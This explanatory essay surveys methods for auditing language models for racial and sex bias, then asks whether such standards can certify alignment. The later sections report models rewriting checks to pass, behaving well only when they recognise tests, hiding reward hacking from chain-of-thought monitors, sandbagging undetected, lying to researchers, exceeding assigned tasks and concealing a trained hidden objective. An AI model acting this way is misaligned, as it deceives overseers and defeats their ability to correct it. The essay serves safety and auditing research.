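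Training for fairness doesn't seem to have created this pattern, because the researchers found a milder form of it in a version of one model that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. They also included the control that Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment lacked, a matched random push. A push toward "female" changed a male answer to a female one, but the random push did not.

They argue that biased activations matter in practice because companies reuse activations as inputs to other software, such as image search and automated screening. A company might use one model's activations to rank job applicants without asking that model for an answer. The activations then work as an output, and an auditor who tested the model's written answers would learn little about how the applicants fare.

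### Implicit bias in people

Fuentes and Mueller compare hidden biases in models with people's unconscious biases, which psychologists have studied for decades. In the race version of the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts faces and words by pressing one of two keys. If she is faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, the test records an automatic preference for white people. Like a probe, the test measures an association but not how that association affects behavior.

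The association predicts behavior only weakly. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), Frederick Oswald and colleagues combined studies that had compared people's test scores with how they treated or judged members of other groups. The average correlation was about 0.15, so scores accounted for roughly 2 percent of the variation in behavior. The test predicted behavior no better than asking people about their attitudes did.

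Changing the association also seems to have little effect on behavior. In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019), Patrick Forscher and colleagues analyzed 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many of the procedures changed people's scores on these measures, usually only slightly, but their effects on behavior were generally trivial. The changes in scores also didn't explain the changes in behavior that occurred.

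Anthony Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek defended the test in 2015 by arguing that a weak bias can cause substantial harm if it affects many people or the same person repeatedly. This argument is even more plausible for a model that screens a million applicants a year. The evidence about changing scores is also limited, because most of the procedures took a single short session and their effects may not have lasted long enough to influence behavior.

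Psychologists can change people's associations only slightly, so they may miss a real effect on behavior. Researchers who steer a model risk the opposite error, because they can push its activations much further than any input would and may produce an effect that never normally occurs. In both cases, measuring an association doesn't replace testing behavior under realistic conditions.

### Decisions or dispositions?

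Suppose further experiments confirmed that Gemma makes equal decisions on ordinary applications but has an association that could make those decisions unequal. Whether the model is unfair would then depend on what fairness is about.

On one view, fairness concerns actual decisions. Decision-makers owe it to people, so a person has a complaint only if the model treats her worse than it should. If Danielle would have received the same answer under any name, she can't object that a researcher could have changed it by altering the model's activations. Most harm-based accounts of wrongful discrimination support this view, because an association that never affects a decision harms nobody.

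On another view, fairness is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Cole was an unfair employer even in the month when no qualified woman applied, because he would have rejected any who did. Van der Wal's account of bias as an underlying disposition also fits this view.

The examples make it hard to deny that dispositions matter, but only some conditions are relevant to them. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, because it would break if someone unpacked and dropped it. A steel mug isn't fragile merely because an industrial press could crush it. Cole would have rejected the next qualified woman who applied, and such an application is an ordinary event, whereas multiplying a model's internal difference by 40 is more like putting the mug in the press.

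The fragility of Gemma's equal treatment is better evidence of an unfair disposition than the steering is, because a lender might easily reword a model's instructions or train it further. The kind of change also matters. A model that becomes biased after a routine rewording has a defect that a model obeying an order to discriminate may not have, although both can cause the same harm.

Someone who thinks dispositions matter can still judge a model by its outputs, by testing it under a wider range of ordinary conditions. A paired test already measures a disposition, because it shows how the model would have decided if the name had been different. Inspecting activations may suggest which conditions to try, but it can't replace the tests because, as Johnson argues, a program can discriminate without a stored stereotype.

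The remaining disagreement is about an association that would never affect the model's outputs, even after an ordinary change to the prompt or model. Calling a model unfair for that association alone means claiming that an internal state can wrong someone without affecting her, and the case for that is weak even when the state is a person's belief. But nobody can test every ordinary change in advance, so an internal difference like Gemma's gives a lender a reason to repeat its paired tests whenever it rewrites the prompt or updates the model, even if no applicant has yet been denied a loan because of the difference.

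## Should race and sex be removed from a model's representations?

A lender worried about an internal difference like Gemma's could repeat its paired tests and also try to remove information about race from the model's activations, so that no rewording or update could make that information affect a decision.

### Why removal is attractive

If a model's activations are statistically independent of sex, every pattern of activations is equally common among men and women. Any decision the model computes from those activations alone must also be independent of sex, because the activations contain no information about it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, trace attempts to build such representations back to at least 2013.

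Unlike a paired test, independence would cover every decision rule that anyone might later build on the activations.

But this guarantee concerns group rates, not individuals. The bank that hid its racial preference behind opposite rules approved each race at the same rate, yet it failed a strict paired test.

### How linear erasure works

Full independence is hard to achieve or even check in a network with thousands of activations, so researchers often aim only to stop linear probes from detecting the attribute. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that a linear probe can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when every group has the same average activations. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so if the groups' averages match, their average scores match too, whatever the weights. A probe trained in the usual way then does best by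 ignoring the activations.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

new activations = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *m*)

Here *x* is the original list of activations and *m* is the average over everyone. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from *x*. To erase a concept from a whole language model, Belrose and colleagues apply the method to each layer in turn.

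A tiny example shows what this achieves. Suppose a model records two numbers about each applicant: suitability (1 for suitable, 0 for unsuitable) and sex (1 for a man, 0 for a woman). Among the applicants, 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women are suitable. After erasure, the only information left is this combination:

suitability − 0.2 × sex

| Applicant | Share of that sex | Number left after erasure |
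|---|---|---|
| Suitable man | 60% | 0.8 |
| Unsuitable man | 40% | −0.2 |
| Suitable woman | 40% | 1.0 |
| Unsuitable woman | 60% | 0.0 |

The average is 0.4 for both men and women, so a linear probe learns nothing about sex. Yet anyone with the table can read each applicant's sex from the number. Decisions based on the number can also be unequal. An employer that interviews everyone above 0.5 will see 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. If it raises the threshold to 0.9, it will interview every suitable woman and no men. Linear erasure is much weaker than independence and, unlike independence, doesn't guarantee that every later decision will be equal.

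### What erasure can leave behind

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the example reflects a general problem. When an attribute is associated with the quality a model is meant to predict, a method can't equalize both the overall averages and the averages among people with the same true label without destroying the useful linear signal. In the example, the overall averages match, but the averages for suitable men and suitable women still differ by 0.2.

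He and colleagues tested this with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. After LEACE, all four models' activations still revealed the erased attribute among people with the same label. In a second experiment on chest X-rays, they tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, but the tube's presence remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

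An auditor could easily misread a failed linear probe. If the probe is tested on the same data that the engineers used to fit the erasure, its failure shows only that the formula worked as designed. A useful check would use new applicants, include nonlinear probes, and look separately at people with similar qualifications.

Their alternative equalizes the averages within each label. In the hiring example, it would remove the number for sex and leave suitability untouched. This fits with treating like cases alike, but it requires trustworthy labels for who is suitable, and it does not narrow the gap between 60 and 40 percent.

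*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) gave an earlier warning about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Other researchers had tried to remove gender bias from them by deleting or isolating the direction that separates "he" from "she". Afterwards, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

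Gonen and Goldberg tested two sets of debiased word embeddings. They took the 1,000 words that had originally leaned most strongly male or female and had a program sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched those leanings 92.5 percent of the time in one set and 85.6 percent in the other, compared with nearly 100 percent before debiasing. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original leaning of 88.9 percent of the words in one set and 96.5 percent in the other.

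These experiments show that associations remain in the representations after removal, but not that a model uses them. They also test stereotypes about words rather than facts about applicants. But they undermine the claim that removal makes software built on the representations safe. Gonen and Goldberg point out that a résumé classifier trained on biased records could still learn to favor men from the remaining associations.

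### Editing a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks had a more practical aim, which was to stop race and sex from changing hiring decisions. They used a technique called affine concept editing, which works at each layer as follows:

1. Average the activations for prompts about white candidates, and separately for prompts about Black candidates.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
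3. Find each group's average position along *u*, and let *b* be the midpoint between them.
4. Move the activations for every new input to that midpoint.

The last step uses this formula, in which *v* is the original list of activations and *v* · *u* is its position along the direction:

new activations = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

If the averages for men and women lie at 6 and 2 along *u*, the midpoint is 4. The edit moves a résumé at 7 and a résumé at 1 both to 4, and changes nothing at right angles to *u*. Ordinary steering would shift both résumés by the same amount, so they would stay 6 apart. Karvonen and Marks subtract one correction for race and another for sex, at every token and every layer.

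They first tried a simpler edit that moved everything to zero instead of the midpoint. It worked for two models, but the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers, probably because zero can be far from any position the network normally produces, while the midpoint lies between two ordinary ones.

Written instructions had failed, but with realistic company details in the prompt, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. The directions came from short synthetic prompts, but they worked on real résumés. The edit also reduced gaps that appeared when the only sign of race was a college such as Morehouse or Emory, which suggests that the models had been responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige. Where the models were already unbiased, the edit changed average acceptance rates by no more than 1.8 points.

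To see whether the edit damaged the models in other ways, Karvonen and Marks gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | Points lost | Score before the edit | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

For Mistral Small and Gemma 2, the loss is small enough that an employer would hardly notice it. A loss of 3.7 points is harder to dismiss, because the model might also become worse at judging everyone's qualifications.

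The gaps are averages, so decisions could still change in opposite directions and cancel out. An employer can use the method only with access to the model's activations, which ruled out commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks claim only to have reduced the influence of the models' concepts of race and sex on these decisions, not to have erased the concepts. Their experiment is good evidence for using internal tools to meet the output standard, but it doesn't support the strict representation standard, because the evidence that the edit worked came from comparing decisions.

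### An edit that depends on the prompt

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success moving an edit from one setting to another. They asked two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, to judge invented university and job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white.

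Nguyen and Tan trained a program to find the part of the activations that carried the effect of race, instead of subtracting averages. If the program had found the right part, copying it from Connor's application into Lakesha's should have the same effect as changing Lakesha's name to Connor. For Gemma, copying it led to the expected decision up to 85 percent of the time. They then replaced this part of every applicant's activations with its average across races.

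To measure bias, they compared decisions about applicants with the same qualifications but different races. The edit reduced Gemma's bias score by 58 percent in admissions and 38 percent in hiring. Deleting the part altogether reduced the admissions score by 81 percent, but in hiring it made the model reject every applicant.

Next, they tried the edit they had developed for admissions in other settings. In hiring, it reduced the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67, but deleting a randomly chosen part of the activations reduced the score to 3.95, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race. When they presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the edit lowered the average acceptance rate from 41 to 4 percent. When the profiles stated race outright, the edit reduced bias, but so did replacing all the activations at that layer with their average.

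Karvonen and Marks may have had better results because they used much larger models, a single direction for each attribute, and a correction at every layer. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the end of the prompt, and their 500-dimensional representation of race may have included details of the prompt's format. Nobody has compared these explanations directly. An employer that edits a model should therefore test it again whenever the prompt changes, even though removal was meant to make such testing unnecessary.

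### When a model does not recognize race

Removal could also make bias worse if a model needs to recognize race to avoid a stereotype. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. To test explicit bias, they asked the model how strongly it agreed with statements such as "black is related to revolver". To test implicit bias, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

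| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment training | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model should score near zero on the explicit test and about 50 percent on the implicit test, because the implicit test forces it to pair the words somehow. Alignment training made the model much better at rejecting stereotypes when asked about them, but more likely to reproduce them when it paired words.

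Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colors. Adding the word "color" to the prompt barely changed its score of 93.6 percent. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for the two words into a question about whether a missing word referred to race or color. Activations from the aligned version shifted the answer toward color, while those from the unaligned version did not strongly favor either answer.

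They then tried to make the aligned 8B model represent race. When they replaced its activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Training the model on 431 examples in which the words referred to race reduced it to 42.4 percent. The changes worked best in the early layers. Training all the layers also reduced explicit bias from 61.1 to 0.5 percent, but the model then gave no answer in about 17 percent of cases.

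It is hard to say how much racial bias the experiment found because the words are ambiguous. Many revolvers are black, and English has long used the color as a metaphor for guilt and evil. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether an answer might offend, but an association that meets it doesn't show that the model would treat a Black applicant worse. Adding race to the activations may have reduced the score simply by changing which meaning of "black" the model was using.

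The results for names support this reading. When Sun and colleagues used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the aligned 70B model's implicit bias was 38.5 percent. A score below 50 means that the model paired the negative words with the Black names less often than with the white names.

That result may also explain why Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing race while Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding race. Suppose alignment training makes models favor Black people whenever the text clearly concerns race. A name on a résumé would trigger this tendency, and removing race from the activations would take away the advantage it gives Black candidates. The bare word "black" would not trigger it, so adding race to the activations would counteract the negative associations of the color. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it. Running both tasks on the same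 model, with and without the edit, would be one way to do so.

### Recognizing race without using a stereotype

An engineer might prefer to remove a stereotype but leave the model able to recognize race. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether this is possible in Gemma 2 9B. The model matched names to races or sexes, which requires legitimate knowledge, and professions to races or sexes, which invites stereotypes. Shan and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into features, then switched off the features that most influenced its answers about names.

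For race, this reduced stereotyping of professions by 34.2 percent and the accuracy of matching names by 2.1 percent. For sex, it reduced stereotyping by 6.1 percent and slightly improved accuracy. Recognition and stereotyping must therefore depend on partly different computations. But most of the measured bias remained, and for race, the model's answers became more balanced about engineers and cashiers but less balanced about janitors and carpenters.

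The choice of features also mattered. One way of selecting features for race increased stereotyping by more than 95 percent, and another reduced the accuracy of matching names by 14.5 percent with little benefit. When Shan and Mueller applied their best method for race and sex to a task about education, the model began to assign a bachelor's degree to nearly every profession, which increased bias by 75.5 percent. An engineer who tested only for racial bias would have missed this.

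Some tasks require a model to recognize attributes such as sex. A doctor assessing sudden abdominal pain has to consider an ectopic pregnancy in a young woman but not in a man, so a medical model that can't represent sex could be dangerous. The relevance of race is more disputed. For years, a standard formula gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function than other patients with the same test results, which could delay their treatment. In 2021, two American kidney organizations recommended a formula that doesn't use race.

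Even when race is irrelevant to treatment, it can be hard to separate from facts that are relevant. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, studied clinical notes that imply a patient's ethnicity, such as one recording the need for a Spanish interpreter. A hospital would want its software to keep that detail. In three models, they found individual units that responded to race and suppressed them, which reduced bias but left substantial effects.

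Detecting discrimination also requires information about race or sex. An auditor can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing which applicants are women, and software that sorts complaints for a regulator has to recognize that a remark about maternity leave may concern sex. Sun and colleagues warn that suppressing sensitive concepts can weaken a model's ability to detect bias. Unlike permanent removal, an edit like Karvonen and Marks's can avoid this problem because it is applied only while the model is running, so a company could switch it on for screening résumés and off for investigating complaints.

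### When equal rates require the attribute

The output standard can conflict with removing race and sex from a model's representations. Suppose again that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are suitable, and that group parity requires the employer to interview the same share of each. If it interviews 50 men and 50 women, it must reject at least 10 suitable men and interview at least 10 unsuitable women. If it interviews 60 of each, it can judge every man correctly but must interview at least 20 unsuitable women.

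Let *r* be the share of each group that the employer interviews. The error rate for men can't be lower than the distance between *r* and 0.60, and the error rate for women can't be lower than the distance between *r* and 0.40. Therefore:

men's error rate + women's error rate ≥ |0.60 − *r*| + |*r* − 0.40| ≥ 0.20

Zhao and Gordon proved that under group parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. One group must therefore have an error rate of at least half that difference, which is 10 percent here. The bound applies to every method, whether or not it uses sex. It also treats the records of who is suitable as correct, even if prejudiced supervisors produced them.

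Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, propose achieving group parity with the fewest errors by estimating each applicant's chance of being suitable and then using a different cutoff for each group. The employer interviews the women just below the original cutoff and rejects the men just above it, because those changes reduce accuracy the least. This preserves the ranking within each sex, but it uses sex openly, which anticlassification forbids and Title VII bars for employment tests.

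Some developers try to avoid the conflict by using sex during training and withholding it when the model makes decisions. Lipton and colleagues built an artificial example in which past employers had hired only on experience. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women had longer hair. A model trained this way to hire men and women at equal rates learned to reward long hair. It nearly equalized the rates, but it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted some long-haired men who would have been rejected on experience alone.

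They found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science, after changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections to imitate past discrimination. Training for parity, which was meant to help women, turned 43 admissions in the test data into rejections. Five of those applicants were women whose other characteristics were more typical of the men.

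Parity training can also make a network encode the attribute more clearly. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues trained networks to identify features in photographs of faces, such as a smile, and penalized them for unequal results between groups. They tested 72 pairings of a feature with a protected attribute, each at 12 penalty strengths. In 71 pairings, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier for a linear probe to read. In one case, the probe's accuracy at identifying sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98 percent.

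The penalty rewards a network for raising one group's scores relative to the other's, and a network that can tell the groups apart can do this with less loss of accuracy. To show that this was happening, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that openly predicted both the feature and the protected attribute, then combined the two predictions:

adjusted score = original score + *a* × predicted attribute + *c*

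Here *a* and *c* are numbers chosen to equalize the results. On some tasks, this formula closely matched the decisions of networks trained with the penalty, even though the networks never received the attribute as an input. Lohaus and colleagues argue that such networks treat people differently because of their race or sex, and that this would often be unlawful in the United States. They don't expect the same result from methods that train a network to keep the attribute out of its representations.

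Even those methods can't avoid the conflict when base rates differ. Deleting the number for sex from the two-number model leaves suitability, which is evidence of sex. To remove that evidence, an engineer could discard suitability and choose applicants at random, or mark one in six suitable men as unsuitable and one in six unsuitable women as suitable, so that 50 percent of each group counts as suitable.

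No probe could detect sex in the resulting number, but only because the engineer had used sex to create it. Each of the 10 suitable men who lost an interview could say he would have got one as a woman. An edit that only stops a name from affecting the decision avoids that complaint, but it leaves the interview rates at 60 and 40 percent.

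## Do the same standards work for certifying that a model is aligned?

Developers also want to know whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intended. Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program so that it passes a set of checks. A misaligned model might instead rewrite the checks so that the broken program passes, then report that the repair worked. A developer can look for such failures in the model's outputs, reasons and internal representations, as an auditor of hiring software can.

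| Standard | A fair hiring model | An aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Its decisions meet a test of equality | It behaves well in tests, even when cheating would pay |
| Reasons | Its stated reasons are legitimate and produced the decision | Its chain of thought honestly states what it is trying to do |
| Representation | Its activations don't contain, or don't use, race or sex | Its activations show no sign that it is deceiving anyone or pursuing a hidden goal |

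The strict version of the representation standard makes little sense for certifying alignment. A model has to represent deception to recognize a fraudulent email or follow the plot of *Othello*, so finding the concept in its activations doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. Evaluators need to find out how the model uses the concept, just as they would with an applicant's sex in résumé screening.

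### Good behavior in a test the model recognizes

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, includes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior.

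OpenAI also tested whether models would cheat, and a critical post called *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* examines that test. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that a model solves by capturing a "flag", and hid a second flag in the software that runs the test. Going after the second flag would be cheating. Sol did so most of the time, and Astra never did. But in at least half of its attempts, Astra discussed in its chain of thought how it would be graded.

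OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming, and it can be harmless. A model that writes "the grader will want a short answer" and gives one may just be following instructions. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" for cases where a model acts on metagaming in a way that undermines what the test result should mean. If Astra left the second flag alone because it suspected a trap, its clean record is poor evidence of what it would do when it doesn't suspect one.

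Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 tasks that it believes are real, but never in a task it recognizes as a test. If it recognized no tests, a developer who ran 10,000 of them should see about ten failures. If it recognizes 99 percent of them, only 100 tests can expose it, and:

chance of a clean record = 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 percent

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, said that because Astra recognized tests so often, its low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

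It is also hard to measure how often a model recognizes a test. OpenAI counts metagaming only when it appears in the chain of thought, and a model might recognize a test without saying so there, just as it can favor a name without mentioning it. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist raised this problem about the 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Anthropic had counted how often the model spontaneously mentioned that a scenario seemed unreal, but only in one of its evaluations. nostalgebraist asked how anyone would know if the model had been faking good behavior throughout.

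However, recognizing a test sometimes made Google's Gemini models act less safely, according to a reader's comment on the post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. One model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and ought to pass. A developer therefore can't correct for recognition just by assuming that the model will behave worse in real use.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

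Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model fell short of its safety standards. The Wall Street Journal's explanation, summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), is that during internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

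The decision shows that behavioral tests can still stop a release even if a good result proves little. If a model deceives its developers in a test, they know it can behave that way without having to estimate how many tests it recognized as tests. The output standard has an advantage here that it lacks in hiring, because a single record of a model lying about its work can be enough to justify an investigation, while an auditor can learn almost nothing from Danielle's rejection without comparing it with Daniel's result.

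That record may not show why the model lied. *Why do models task game* investigates "task gaming", in which a model satisfies the check on a task without doing what the user wanted. A model might do this out of crude habit, because it misunderstood the request, or as a deliberate attempt to get a better score. The study found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behavior depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A crude habit would not be so sensitive to those beliefs. Knowing whether the model gamed the task on purpose helps in deciding how to retrain it and in predicting what it will do when nobody checks.

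### Penalizing what a model writes

A chain of thought could reveal such motives directly, and there is good evidence that it often does. In the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. GPT-4o could catch far more reward hacking when it read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

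The researchers then lowered the model's training reward when the monitor found evidence of a hack in its reasoning. A little of this training made the model more capable and better aligned, but with more of it, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while it continued to hack.

Google later got a similar result by accident when, in a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the consequences, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the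 run to 36.4 percent by the end.

If those solution features are a good guide to the number of hacks, the figures imply the following:

| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of hacks that the reasoning mentioned would have fallen by only about 10 percent, compared with 61 percent for hacking-related words. A developer who tracked only those words would have thought that training had removed most of the hacking, when the number of hacks the reasoning did not mention had roughly quadrupled. The reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks at the end, so monitoring it still had some use.

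Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could not apply to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in the other run, although it comes from a single comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

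Leaving a model's reasoning alone during training may not be enough to keep it honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that trained open models with a KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep a model's outputs close to its original ones. One model learned to cheat while writing as though it were solving the problem. The penalty was not aimed at honesty, but text about solving a problem is probably closer to what the model originally wrote than text about cheating.

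These experiments suggest that penalizing a hiring model for mentioning race in its reasoning could stop the mentions without removing the model's racial preference. An auditor who read only the reasoning would then record an improvement in fairness.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. This could mean that Astra behaved better or that it concealed more, and its reasoning alone can't show which. OpenAI did find that when researchers told Astra to underperform without getting caught, the company's monitors didn't detect the underperformance.

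The reasons standard still has an advantage in alignment, because many harmful plans, unlike rejecting a résumé, require steps that are hard to complete without writing them down. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A chain of thought can also reveal a motive that no tester thought to look for. Its value depends heavily on how the developer trained the model, so anyone relying on it would need to know what the training rewarded and penalized.

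### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Evidence from activations is attractive because a model may have less control over its activations than over what it writes. In the Anthropic-led study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could use such evidence. They first trained a model to pursue an objective its developers would not want, which was to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training.

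To create this objective, they wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on the documents and then trained it to exploit most of the preferences. The model also began to exploit some preferences it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

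Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants more than behavioral tests, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. That data included documents describing the preferences the model exploited, and there might be no such documents for a goal that arose unintentionally. The teams also investigated a model that had a hidden objective. When a developer audits a new model and finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goal, or the audit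 may have missed one.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by testing the auditors. They deliberately train "model organisms", models with known flaws, and see whether an audit finds the flaws. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) lists such trials among its evidence that Claude Opus 4 lacked consistent dangerous goals, along with an alignment audit and a discussion of whether deception could have distorted the evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly used instructed biases to check their search for unmentioned factors. In both cases, a high success rate applies to flaws like the planted ones, and natural flaws may be harder to find.

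Developers do not yet rely on activations as they do on behavior. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra cites tests, simulated tasks and monitoring, but no evidence from activations. It concludes that, because informative reasoning has declined, developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought.

### What could replace the matched pair?

In hiring, an auditor can change "Daniel" to "Danielle" and keep everything else the same. Alignment has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can produce the decision that a well-intentioned copy of the model would have made. The closest substitute is to change whether the model thinks anyone is watching. The study of task gaming did something similar by varying beliefs about oversight. In the tests of Google's models, removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the prompt reduced sabotage, so the wording had contributed to it.

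These comparisons are harder to interpret than a paired test of names. An applicant's name should not affect whether she gets an interview, but a model may reasonably check its work more carefully when it expects a strict grader. The auditor also can't ensure that the model believes the prompt. If the auditor offers a model control of a power station as a test, the model may doubt the offer however carefully it is worded, and the auditor can't make the offer real.

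*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* instead uses tasks in which an aligned model would have no reason to take certain actions. The models reviewed or wrote code in Google's alignment research software, where they could tamper with safeguards such as a monitor of their reasoning. The researchers did not insert any weaknesses, because the ordinary task already provided the opportunity. Such tasks remove the need for a matched pair when the wrong action is clear in advance, but they don't help with actions that are sometimes legitimate, such as changing a faulty check.

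Researchers with access to a model's activations have another substitute. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it looked for directions in the activations that distinguished tests from real use. It then weakened those directions while the model took alignment tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. Researchers can thus compare two runs of the same prompt in which the only intended difference is the model's recognition of the test.

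The strongest reason to give internal evidence more weight in alignment than in fairness may be that an alignment auditor may have no prompt that a capable model can't distinguish from real use, whereas a hiring auditor can just change the name. Auditors can try to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested, but this has the same problems as other forms of steering. It might also make the model less cautious in general, and an increase in misbehavior would then overstate how much the model misbehaves outside tests.

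### No agreed feature to look for

A researcher who trains a probe for sex can label each résumé "man" or "woman". To train one for deception, she needs examples of a model deceiving someone, and the easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple instructed lies and role-play, then tested them on more realistic cases in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

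When the researchers set the probe to mistakenly flag 1 percent of ordinary responses, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones. This is impressive for a probe trained on such artificial examples, but they did not consider it good enough to be a robust defense. A hidden goal is even harder to label because the auditor doesn't know what the goal is, and the model may not lie about it until someone asks.

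One could instead look for signs that a model's decisions depend on the right considerations. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposes this under the name "mechanistic alignment". Its criterion is that features relevant to ethics must cause a model's moral judgments, even when the wording of the question changes. This requires an aligned model to use certain features, whereas fairness requires a model not to use sex.

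In their own experiment, they only observed the model. They gave it 54 moral questions, including versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose between one death and five. An automated system had labeled each neuron, or individual unit in the network, by what it seemed to respond to. About 5 percent of the active neurons it listed had labels related to ethics. The most active of these typically ranked third by strength of activation in the trolley questions and ninth in the others.

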